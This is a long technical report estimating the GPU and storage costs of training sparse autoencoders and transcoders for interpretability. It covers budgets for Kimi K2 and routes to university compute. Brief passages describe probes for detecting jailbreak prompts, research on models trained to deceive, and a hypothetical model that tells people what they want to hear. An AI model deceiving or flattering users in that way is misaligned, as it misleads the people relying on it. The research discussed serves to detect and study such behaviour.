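| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower transcoder | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLT | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

So in later layers, much of what a transcoder does is copy neurons the model already has. The copies may still be cleaner than the originals. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature that copied a neuron was active about a third as often as the neuron itself.

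The other latents are harder to trust. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the latents that appeared in both. Widening the dictionary from about 32,000 latents to 1 million raised the count only from 9,800 to 22,000, and about half of the 22,000 were neuron features.

Two details weaken the case against wide dictionaries. The widest transcoders trained on fewer than 500 tokens per latent, compared with 2,500 for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, so many latents may have had too little training to converge. The result also depends on the recipe. With JumpReLU and 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest.

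They also revisited Anthropic's comparison. Ameisen and colleagues had set weakly active neurons to zero, and these thresholded neurons did worse than transcoders at both reconstructing the MLP outputs and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output y at each layer:

ŷ = W y + b

With this correction, neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, although they reconstructed the outputs less accurately. For Gemma 3 4B, the maps need about 200 times fewer weights than transcoders with 262,000 latents per layer. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the maps were trained partly on the model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only on reconstruction. A fairer test would fine-tune the transcoders on predictions too.

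Transcoders still have clear advantages for some work. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The best transcoder latent was most active on text containing the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with 0% for the best neuron. Google's transcoders also gave higher replacement scores than neurons in attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, but the TopK transcoders did not.

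Neurons may be more competitive in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more of them. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer they replace, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

Their own bill shows what such a comparison costs:

| Work | H200 hours |
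|---|---|
| TopK transcoders for one layer | about 300 |
| Five TopK transcoder sets for all layers of Gemma 3 4B | about 140 |
| JumpReLU experiments | 225 to 350 |
| Activations for the probing tests | about 75 |
| Attribution graphs | about 65 |
| Activations for the interpretability tests | about 40 |
| Two-word phrases | about 30 |
| Other case studies and measurements | up to about 21 |

The reported total is 1,000 to 1,200 hours, slightly more than the entries add up to. At $2 per hour, that is $2,000 to $2,400. About three-quarters of the listed time went to training transcoders. Starting the encoder from neuron directions instead of random ones made transcoders cheaper to train, because training converged faster. It also left fewer dead latents.

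### SAEs at a few layers

A team can also train SAEs at only a few layers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses four, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. The usual method needs three at every layer, or 126 for Gemma 2 9B. Training four SAEs with 16,000 latents each would take roughly 6 H100 hours, compared with the 200 estimated earlier for the full set.

Four are enough for some questions because later layers can only use information in the residual stream. For each task, the program adjusts a mask, which keeps or removes each latent, until the few remaining latents reproduce the model's preference for the right answer. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents and no error nodes.

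The method also helped the researchers find a flaw in the model. Gemma's task was to predict whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary would cause an error, and the circuit relied on latents that detect repeated words. The researchers therefore swapped the dictionary's keys and values, so that the name appeared in the dictionary but looking it up would still cause an error. Gemma gave the error message a probability of only 7.8%, and its top prediction was a number.

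Widely spaced SAEs show which information the model carries forward, but not where or how it computes that information. They also work poorly when the model only has to retain information. For example, to carry a name from the start of the model to the end, the circuit needs a latent for that name in all four SAEs.

### Modelling only what fine-tuning changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained small transcoders to explain how a reasoning model differs from its base model. At each layer, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP block with

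MLP_base(x) + T(x)

where MLP_base is the base model's block and T is the adapter. Only the adapter trains, so its latents describe what fine-tuning changed in the MLP blocks. They don't describe changes to attention, which stays as it is in the reasoning model.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the adapters had 8,192 latents per layer. With an L0 between 0.1 and 10, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's in 9% to 14% of cases, compared with 28.5% when using the base model's MLP blocks without adapters. Hu and colleagues traced the use of words like "Wait" to about 5,600 latents, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these latents from the adapters more than halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

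Training took 4.5 days on two A100s, or 216 GPU hours. A 32-billion-parameter model took just over eight days on three H200s, or about 600 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, these runs would cost about $430 and $1,200.

The adapters save less compute than their size suggests. With a hidden size of 3,584 and 380 million training tokens, the dense formula gives about 2 H100 hours for the 7B adapter. The actual run used the equivalent of about 70 H100 hours, based on the two chips' peak speeds. Most of that time probably went to running the language models, because the adapters train on final predictions as well as internal activations. Ordinary PLTs for the same model, with 131,000 latents per layer and 1 billion tokens, would take about 90 H100 hours. The adapters therefore mainly save work on interpretation, because they have far fewer latents to label and far fewer active on each token.

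### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help with a practical task: detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

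The ordinary probe generalized better than the SAE probes. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on new datasets and jailbreaks. No single SAE latent fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap between the single-latent probe and the ordinary one. Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on new data, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

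The difference in compute time is also large. If the 4,046 training prompts averaged 200 tokens, collecting their activations would take about half a minute on an H100. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents for one layer of the same model takes about 25 hours.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods could also find such accidental patterns. It also compares SAE probes with standard classifiers under difficult conditions, and the same researchers' summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports no consistent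 advantage for SAEs.

Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to comparing models before and after fine-tuning, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They based this decision on several groups' negative results as well as their own. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

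Google released *Gemma Scope 2* later the same year. Training its every-layer dictionaries alone cost about $190,000, by the earlier estimate. Its technical report has six authors, all of whom had also signed the negative results. The two decisions are compatible, because Google's documentation presents the suite as a tool for analysing complex behaviour and debugging problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and the team still recommended SAEs for this kind of exploratory work. But the release doesn't show that the suite is worth its cost.

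### The case for paying

A linear probe can only find a concept that somebody has already labelled. If a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why, researchers don't know what to label. A dictionary gives them a list of candidate explanations, and they can use the same dictionary for the next problem.

Sometimes researchers know which concept they want to detect but can't get data that isolates it. Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the results with the DeepMind team, gives the example of a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what they want to hear. If both would produce the same answers in all the available data, a probe trained on that data can't learn to distinguish them. Marks had earlier helped remove a classifier's reliance on gender by choosing SAE latents to switch off, without any data that isolated gender.

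Later, simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task. Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence but not the argument. Another participant in the exchange with Marks doubted that the problem would arise often, because a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could create better data instead.

Marks also argues that the probing test is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality. Even an SAE that separated every concept perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. The DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs failed to find a concept people care about.

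The best argument for using large dictionaries in circuit tracing is that they make graphs easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues say that CLTs improved their graphs enough to justify the investment, but that applying the same tools to neurons can still produce useful insights.

### Which disputes are about cost

Neurons and transcoders can both produce a graph of the same prompt, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether the transcoder saves enough staff time to cover its price. One finding takes about $900 of staff time by the earlier estimate. If a CLT cut that by 10% compared with neurons, it would save $90 per finding. A $3,000 CLT for Gemma 2 2B would then pay for itself after about 33 findings, and a $250,000 CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku after about 2,800. A lab that replaces its models every few months would have little time to make 2,800 findings.

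The 10% is only an assumption. Shabalin and Piotrowski relied on automated scores and ran no systematic human evaluation, so their results don't show which kind of graph people understand faster. Timing researchers on the same prompts with both kinds would give a measured figure. A group that can download a dictionary doesn't need this calculation, since it can try both at almost no cost.

The dispute over probes is about how useful SAEs are. Smith and colleagues used SAEs that Google had already trained, and the linear probe still performed better, so cheaper training wouldn't have changed the result. The case for dictionaries would have to rest on problems where nobody can label the concept in advance. There, they should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses, such as questioning the model or searching its training data.

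## A worked budget for a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2 is a good test case because it is close to frontier scale and its dimensions are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, the model card from the Chinese company that develops it, lists 61 layers, a hidden size of 7,168 and 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about:

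6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0e24 FLOP, or 1.65 million H100 hours

The budgets below are for an SAE at one layer and for a CLT as large as Anthropic's biggest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are estimates from the earlier formulas, because nobody has published the full cost of either kind of project.

### GPU and storage prices

In late November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The estimates for the smaller projects use $2 per hour, so their GPU bills would be 48% higher at this rate.

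Newer Nvidia chips are worse value than the H100 for this work. An H200 does arithmetic no faster and has about 1.8 times the memory, but it rents for $6.88, 2.3 times as much as an H100. A B200 has roughly 2.3 times the H100's peak speed but rents for $9.52, 3.2 times as much.

Rental prices for the same chip also vary. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). It is also unclear whether prices are rising or falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, but the H100 price in the November figures had risen 2.1% in a week.

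The budgets use $2.95 per GPU hour. The storage price is still $20 per terabyte per month, which is an assumption, not a market quote.

### Budget A: one SAE for one layer

This budget is for an SAE with 1 million latents, trained on 3 billion tokens, the amount of text Goodfire used for its Kimi SAE. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, but that a model of this size needs billions. Goodfire doesn't report the width of its SAE, so 1 million latents is an assumption.

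| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 480 GPU hours | $1,400 |
| Training the SAE | 140 H100 hours | $410 |
| Storage for one month | 33 TB | $660 |
| One label per latent from a small model | 1 million labels | $180 |
| Total | | $2,700 |

Running the model accounts for more than half of this cost and is the hardest part to do efficiently. Without Goodfire's optimised pipeline, collecting activations could have cost up to $38,000.

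The collection cost also depends on which GPUs can hold the model. Moonshot stores K2 Base at one byte per parameter, so the weights take up about 1 TB. Eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory, while eight H200s have about 1.1 TB. If Goodfire's 480 hours were on H200s, collection would cost $3,300 and the total would be $4,600.

Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1 are a second public case at nearly this scale. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the same hidden size and number of layers as Kimi K2, so the dense formula gives the same training compute for any SAE width and number of tokens. Goodfire trained one SAE on general reasoning and another on mathematics, but doesn't say how much compute they took. It released both, along with databases of the passages that activate each latent most strongly, because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1. A group can therefore study the latents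 without paying for a node of GPUs, although it still needs one to run interventions.

The R1 work also shows that an SAE for a reasoning model needs extra checks. Unusually large activations normally appear at the very start of a response, but in R1 they also appeared near the end of its stock opening, a phrase like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Low-precision training fails worst on large activations, so a team working on such a model should measure reconstruction at both positions. Steering R1 worked only after this opening, and pushing some latents too far made the model return to its original behaviour. Tests of a latent's effect therefore need several positions and strengths, which adds more staff time than GPU time.

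### Budget B: a CLT for every layer

Anthropic's largest Haiku CLT had 30 million latents and trained on about 16 billion tokens. On Kimi K2, each latent would have one encoder and an average of 31 decoders:

Parameters: 30 million × 7,168 × 32 = 6.9 trillion

Training compute: 6 × 6.9 trillion × 16 billion = 6.6e23 FLOP, or 370,000 H100 hours

Activations: 16 billion × 61 × 2 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 28 PB

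The CLT would have nearly seven times as many parameters as Kimi K2, and training it would take 22% of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 2,600 GPU hours | $7,600 |
| Training the CLT | 370,000 H100 hours | $1.08 million |
| Storage for one month | 28 PB | $560,000 |
| One label per latent from a small model | 30 million labels | $5,300 |
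| Total | | $1.65 million |

The collection figure assumes Goodfire's speed per token. Ameisen and colleagues note that collecting from every layer takes no more arithmetic than collecting from one, but multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers. With two vectors per layer, each node would have to send 24 GB per second. If the network or disks made collection five times slower, it would still cost only about $38,000.

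Memory determines the size of the cluster. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimiser state take up 110 TB, which is all the memory on about 1,400 H100s. At 50% efficiency, that many GPUs would finish training in 11 days.

The GPUs probably wouldn't reach 50% efficiency. If the team splits the CLT by latent, each step on 4,096 tokens takes about 250 milliseconds of arithmetic. The GPUs then have to add up partial reconstructions of 7.2 GB each, which takes about 290 milliseconds at 50 GB per second. For Gemma 2 2B, the same exchange took only a fifth as long as the arithmetic. Unless the exchange and the arithmetic overlap, efficiency on Kimi would drop to about 23%, so splitting the decoder by output dimension is nearly a requirement at this scale.

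The budget also covers only one successful run. Trial runs on smaller CLTs would add only about 12% to the compute if each had a third of the latents and tokens of the next one up. Ameisen and colleagues set the learning rate roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the FLOP, which gives a starting point for extrapolating from small runs. The sparsity penalty is harder to predict, because they had to raise it to stop L0 from growing as the Haiku CLTs got larger. A wrong guess at full size could cost another $1 million.

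### Which inputs move the total most

The table changes one input of Budget B at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Training, H100 hours | Total cost | Compared with Budget B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million latents and 160 billion tokens | 37 million | $114 million | 69 times |
| 300 million latents, same tokens | 3.7 million | $11.4 million | 6.9 times |
| 7% efficiency instead of 50% | 2.6 million | $8.3 million | 5.0 times |
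| H100s at $3.53 per hour | 370,000 | $1.87 million | 1.13 times |
| 6 bytes per parameter instead of 16 | 370,000 | $1.65 million | No change |
| H100s at $2.74 per hour | 370,000 | $1.58 million | 0.95 times |
| Streaming activations instead of storing them | 370,000 | $1.10 million | 0.66 times |
| Sparse decoding and a better split, at the 2.9-fold gain measured on Qwen3-8B | 127,000 | $950,000 | 0.57 times |
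| PLTs with the same number of latents | 23,000 | $640,000 | 0.39 times |
| Sparse kernels at their theoretical 30-fold saving | 12,000 | $610,000 | 0.37 times |

The number of latents affects the compute budget most, especially if training tokens grow with it. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly less than in proportion to the number of latents, so the top row is closer to their practice than the second. The top row would take 22 times the compute of pretraining Kimi K2. The gain in quality would be modest. If unexplained variance falls with width as it did on Qwen3-8B, ten times as many latents would reduce it by about 31%.

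The CLT-Forge run achieved 7% efficiency. At that level, training the CLT would take more GPU hours than pretraining the model at 50% efficiency.

With a 30-fold saving from sparse kernels, the GPUs would cost about $44,000, far less than the $560,000 for disks. A month of storage costs as much as the forward passes for about 74 training runs, so a team should stream the activations instead of storing them. Streaming wouldn't need much extra hardware. The CLT would use about 17,000 tokens per second over 11 days, and Goodfire's pipeline produced 14,000 on one node. A shuffle buffer of a million tokens would take 1.75 TB of main memory, which a few servers could hold.

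Storing state in low precision reduces the smallest possible cluster from about 1,400 H100s to 520, which could decide whether a team can run the job. The cost doesn't change, because the amount of arithmetic stays the same. For CLTs, however, the optimiser state usually has to stay in 32 bits, which raises the minimum to about 1,000 H100s.

These changes also interact, so their savings don't simply multiply. With streaming and the full 30-fold saving, the whole project would cost about $50,000. The CLT on Qwen3-8B, which already used sparse decoding and the better split, took five times as many GPU hours as the dense formula gives at 50% efficiency. At the same ratio, the Kimi CLT would cost $5.4 million even with streaming. The hundredfold gap between the two estimates comes entirely from how well the software uses the GPUs.

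### What a mixture-of-experts layer changes

In 60 of Kimi K2's 61 layers, the MLP block consists of 384 small networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 384 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so a layer contains about 788,000 neurons but uses only about 18,000 of them on any token.

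The simplest approach is to ignore this structure and train one transcoder on the block's input and combined output. Budget B assumes this, and the ordinary training program works unchanged. But the transcoder has to reproduce the behavior of the router as well as the experts. A tiny change in the input can swap one expert for another and make the output jump, which doesn't happen in a dense MLP block.

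The CLT may also be too narrow. Its 30 million latents work out to about 490,000 per layer, fewer than the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski's minimum of four latents per neuron would require about 190 million latents for the whole model, so the 300-million-latent rows in the table are closer to a realistic size than Budget B.

A team could instead train a separate transcoder for each expert and treat the router's choices as fixed, just as circuit tracing already does with attention patterns. With four latents per neuron, each transcoder would have 8,192 latents. A token would pass through only nine of them per layer, so the dense training compute for 16 billion tokens would be:

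6 × (60 × 9 × 2 × 8,192 × 7,168) × 16 billion = 6.1e21 FLOP, or 3,400 H100 hours

That is about $10,000, much less than the CLT would cost. The team could train one layer at a time on about nine H100s. Each expert would train on 1 token in 48 on average, or about 330 million tokens, which is plenty for 8,192 latents.

This design has drawbacks too. Its graphs wouldn't explain why the router chose an expert, and several experts might learn separate latents for the same concept, as in Switch SAEs. The program would also need each active expert's output separately, not just their sum. That means ten vectors per layer instead of two, or about 140 PB for the whole run, which is too much to store. The estimate is only arithmetic, and a team should test the design on a small mixture-of-experts model before planning around it. GPT-OSS 20B is convenient because it already has a CLT that could serve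 as a baseline.

### Rescaling to a newer model

Moonshot's 2026 successor, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active on each token, but the hidden size is still 7,168. Training an SAE for one layer would therefore take the same 140 H100 hours. Collecting the activations would take 1,560 GPU hours at the same efficiency, about 3.3 times as long as before. The weights take about 1.4 TB even at four bits each, so the model no longer fits on eight H200s.

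A CLT with 30 million latents would take 1.5 times the compute, or about 550,000 H100 hours, because K3 has 93 layers. Keeping latents per layer constant would raise this to 840,000 hours, or $2.5 million. K3 also uses a different attention mechanism in 69 of its layers and combines layer outputs differently. Circuit-tracing software that assumes standard attention and an ordinary residual stream would need new code, and most of that expense would be staff time.

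### What outsiders can't know about closed models

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden size and number of layers are secret, outsiders can only guess what its CLT cost. Plausible values give very different bills:

| If Haiku had the dimensions of | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53,000 | $160,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 130,000 | $380,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 370,000 | $1.08 million |

These figures all assume 50% efficiency. Outsiders don't know what efficiency Anthropic achieved, how many large runs failed, or what it pays for compute, so the true cost could fall outside this range.

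Outsiders can't settle the question by training their own CLT on Haiku either. Anthropic's public interface returns text, not activations, and Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT partly on the model's fine-tuning data, which Anthropic hasn't released.

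## Which projects fit a university budget

University groups rarely pay for GPUs by the hour. Most use machines their institution already owns or apply for free time on a national supercomputer. A short application can get a group $9,000 worth of computing time, even though a student with no cloud budget may be unable to run a job that needs $400 of rented GPUs. The number of GPUs a group can use at once and the speed of the network between them often limit a project more than its total cost does.

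### What academic groups have

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs, just over half used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. The median paper used computing power equivalent to four A100 data-centre GPUs. University groups probably have somewhat less, because the sample includes papers with industry authors, who reported more powerful hardware.

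An older survey found similar limits. In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. They could usually get one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks in better-equipped groups. A professor at an American liberal arts college had a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which are gaming GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. Waits for a GPU could reach two or three days and grew longer before conference deadlines.

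Interpretability researchers also share these machines with the rest of the university. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) recorded ten days of use on one university's GPU cluster, during which computer science held 4.9% of the reserved GPU time and chemistry held 38.2%. Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

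Running four A100s for a week gives the equivalent of about 210 H100 hours, and a month gives about 890. By Anthropic's estimate, a week would therefore provide enough compute to train a CLT on Gemma 2 2B. But training that CLT takes 1.0 TB of GPU memory, and four A100s have at most 320 GB.

### Free time on national systems

Several governments give researchers far more computing time than this. The table lists the main routes in the US, the UK and the EU.

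| Route | Size of an award | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US, ACCESS Explore | About 3,000 H100 hours | Half at first, the rest after a progress report |
| US, ACCESS Discover | About 11,250 H100 hours | Same as Explore |
| US, NAIRR start-up | Varies | One system for up to three months, review within two weeks |
| US, NAIRR research | Varies | Decision within three months, 12 months to use the time |
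| UK, Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | Access about a month after applying, three months to use the time |
| UK, AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | Six or 12 months, fixed deadlines |
| EU, AI for Science | Fixed allocation | Cut-off every two months, one month of review, 12 months to use the time |

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), awards credits that researchers exchange for time on university supercomputers. Explore projects can get up to 400,000 credits and Discover projects up to 1.5 million, according to ACCESS's *Use credits*. The H100 figures in the table are for DeltaAI, a system at the University of Illinois. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* says researchers can request at most 11,250 hours through these two levels, and the Explore figure in the table is that maximum reduced in proportion to the credits.

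The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot suits this field well because interpretability is one of its focus areas. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal of up to three pages with a detailed calculation of the GPU hours, and lists leaving out that calculation among the common mistakes. A group can make a first estimate with a FLOP formula, then use a start-up project to measure its real efficiency before asking for more computing time. One award, mentioned in NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, gave the protein researcher David Baker 5,000 hours on a Texas system.

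In the UK, the Gateway route offers time on two public supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Zenith. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a light review followed by a partly random draw, with priority for people who haven't used the systems before. Using 10,000 GPU hours in three months means keeping nearly five GPUs busy day and night, so a group should have working code before it applies. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a larger route, AI Open Access, for priority areas such as medicine, fusion and AI-driven scientific discovery. An interpretability group would have to show that its project fits one of these areas. The 2026 *AI Open Access call* closed on 17 July.

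EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, runs separate calls for companies and scientists. Its *FAQs AI Factories* directs academics to the AI for Science call, and a presentation by EuroHPC (2026) gives the timetable. High demand can make parts of some machines unavailable, according to its *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*. Canada has already supported work of this kind. Draye and colleagues thank Ontario, the Canadian government and the sponsors of Toronto's Vector Institute for resources used to build CLT-Forge.

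An award doesn't guarantee that GPUs will be available. The operator of an American system can refuse a credit exchange if the machine is too busy, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. In an early estimate, CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the pilot's total capacity at about 5,000 H100s, but most of the machines also served other users, and no single project could use them all.

Access is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of the computing time on these national systems from 2014 to 2023. Smaller institutions often lack the staff to help with applications. The award that currently funds ACCESS ends in 2027. NAIRR's future looks more secure, because NSF has committed $35 million over five years to an operations centre that will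 turn the pilot into a permanent service (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

### Cloud grants and shared inference

Cloud companies also donate computing time, but a group can't count on it. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia to the NAIRR pilot as paused, and those from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park as open. NSF says Voltage Park is contributing one million H100 hours, which would be about 1,100 hours each if shared equally among the roughly 900 teams and educators the pilot has supported. The pilot also offers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could cover the cost of labelling latents.

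Shared inference helps with models that are too large for a group's own GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service led by Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write a short program with its NNsight library, and the service runs it inside the model's forward pass, so they can read or change activations without renting a node. For circuit tracing, this suits the last stage of a project, when a researcher tests a proposed mechanism by switching latents on and off.

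A shared service is much less suitable for collecting training data. The activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 fill 43 TB before compression, and downloading them at 100 MB per second would take five days. Dictionary training also needs long, uninterrupted use of a model, which is hard for a shared service to provide. Researchers who need only a few graphs for a small model can use Neuronpedia's hosted graphs without a GPU.

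### Projects by cost

The table uses the late-November price of $2.95 per H100 hour for every GPU, except in the first row, which uses the published price. The two Kimi K2 rows also include the cost of storage and labels.

| Cost | Project | GPU hours | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 | Six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B | Under 1 (estimate) | Queue for a GPU |
| Under $10 | 28 SAEs on Qwen3-0.6B (self-published model card) | 3 | Checking quality |
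| $34 to $86 | SAEs or transcoders for every layer of a 7B model | 12 to 29 (estimate) | Software efficiency |
| $400 | CLT on Llama 3.2 1B | 136 | GPU memory and storage |
| $640 | Transcoder adapters for a 7B reasoning model | 216 | Long runs on two GPUs |
| $2,700 | SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 | 620 (partly estimated) | Running the model |
| $3,800 | 453 SAEs for three Qwen3 models | 1,300 (estimate) | Queue time for 453 separate jobs |
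| $14,000 | CLT on Qwen3-8B | 4,900 (estimate) | Fast network between machines |
| $100,000 | *Gemma Scope* | 35,000 (estimate) | 20 PiB of storage |
| $1.65 million | CLT on Kimi K2 | 370,000 (estimate) | More than 1,000 GPUs at once |

#### Under $100

The $1 figure comes from a researcher who worked on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. The figure covers generating the activations and training six SAEs at different sparsity levels on 200 million tokens. The formulas give 0.5 to 0.9 H100 hours, depending on whether the forward pass stops at the SAE's layer. That is $1.50 to $2.60 at the late-November price, so the claim is realistic. One RTX 3090 could do the same job in about 12 hours at 50% efficiency, so the liberal arts college with four of them could run it.

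A run of this size is large enough to test a new activation function or training loss. A group can try 100 ideas for a few hundred dollars and could leave much of the routine work to an AI agent. A group that only wants latents to study doesn't need to train anything, because *Gemma Scope* already provides wider dictionaries for every layer of this model.

Training SAEs for every layer of a small model takes little more compute. In the self-published model card *qwen3-0.6b-SAE*, the developer juiceb0xc0de reports training an SAE with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 28 layers. Training all 28 took about three hours on one rented RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU. Renaming the online repository during training caused a restart, and one layer's SAE fell far outside the expected range for sparsity and reconstruction. The card gives only basic quality measures, so anyone who wants to use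 these SAEs should test them first.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues estimate that training SAEs or transcoders with about 32,000 latents at each of 28 layers takes 2.1e19 FLOP, including running the model on 380 million tokens. At 50% of peak speed, this would take 12 H100 hours. Their own adapters needed an estimated 4.8e19 FLOP and took 216 A100 hours, which means the GPUs ran at about 20% of their peak speed. At that efficiency, the SAEs or transcoders would take 29 H100 hours and cost $86. Training one layer's SAE or transcoder takes less than 4 GB of memory, so a group with one 80 GB GPU can train several at a time.

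#### Hundreds of dollars

At this level, GPU memory starts to limit which projects are possible. CLT-Forge's run on Llama 3.2 1B used eight H100s for 17 hours, but a typical group could probably repeat it on four A100s. With 16-bit weights and gradients and a 32-bit optimiser state, the CLT takes about 230 GB, which leaves nearly 90 GB for the model and its activations. If the A100s ran at the same share of their peak speed as the H100s, training would take four to five days.

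A much larger CLT won't fit on one machine. Eight 80 GB GPUs can hold at most 53 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, fewer than the 65 billion in Anthropic's example for Gemma 2 2B. A group whose cluster can't connect several machines has to use fewer latents or train PLTs one layer at a time.

Storing activations can use more of an allocation than training. One ACCESS credit covers about 1 GB of storage, although the rate varies between systems. An H100 hour on DeltaAI uses roughly 130 credits, judging by the Discover limit. At these rates, storing the Llama run's uncompressed activations, 39 TB by the storage formula, would use as many credits as 290 H100 hours, more than twice as many as the training run. Compressing the activations to 11 TB reduces this to about 80 hours, and recomputing them during training avoids the need to store them.

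Groups that want to study circuits can often skip this tier because published CLTs exist for Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, the two smallest Gemma 3 models and GPT-OSS 20B. Training the 13 released transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared would have been a large project. Excluding the training of their own transcoders, their experiments took only about 230 H200 hours.

Released dictionaries are less useful for a newly fine-tuned model. Transcoder adapters are therefore a good university project, because researchers can use them to study a specific pair of models that no general suite covers.

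#### Thousands of dollars

An SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 often costs less than sending a small group to a conference, but few universities could easily run the model. The weights need at least eight H200s, and Goodfire used 80 GPUs to collect activations overnight. A group could do the collection on one node in about two and a half days, if its cluster allows jobs that long and the optimised pipeline works on its hardware. With Goodfire's released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a group doesn't need to collect activations or train an SAE. It could also test those SAEs' latents without its own node by using a shared inference service that hosts R1.

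Full suites of SAEs are cheaper to train than the Google examples suggest. Training the Alibaba team's 453 SAEs for Qwen3 models would fit within an ACCESS Explore award. Each SAE is a separate training job, so a group can run the jobs one after another on whatever GPUs are free.

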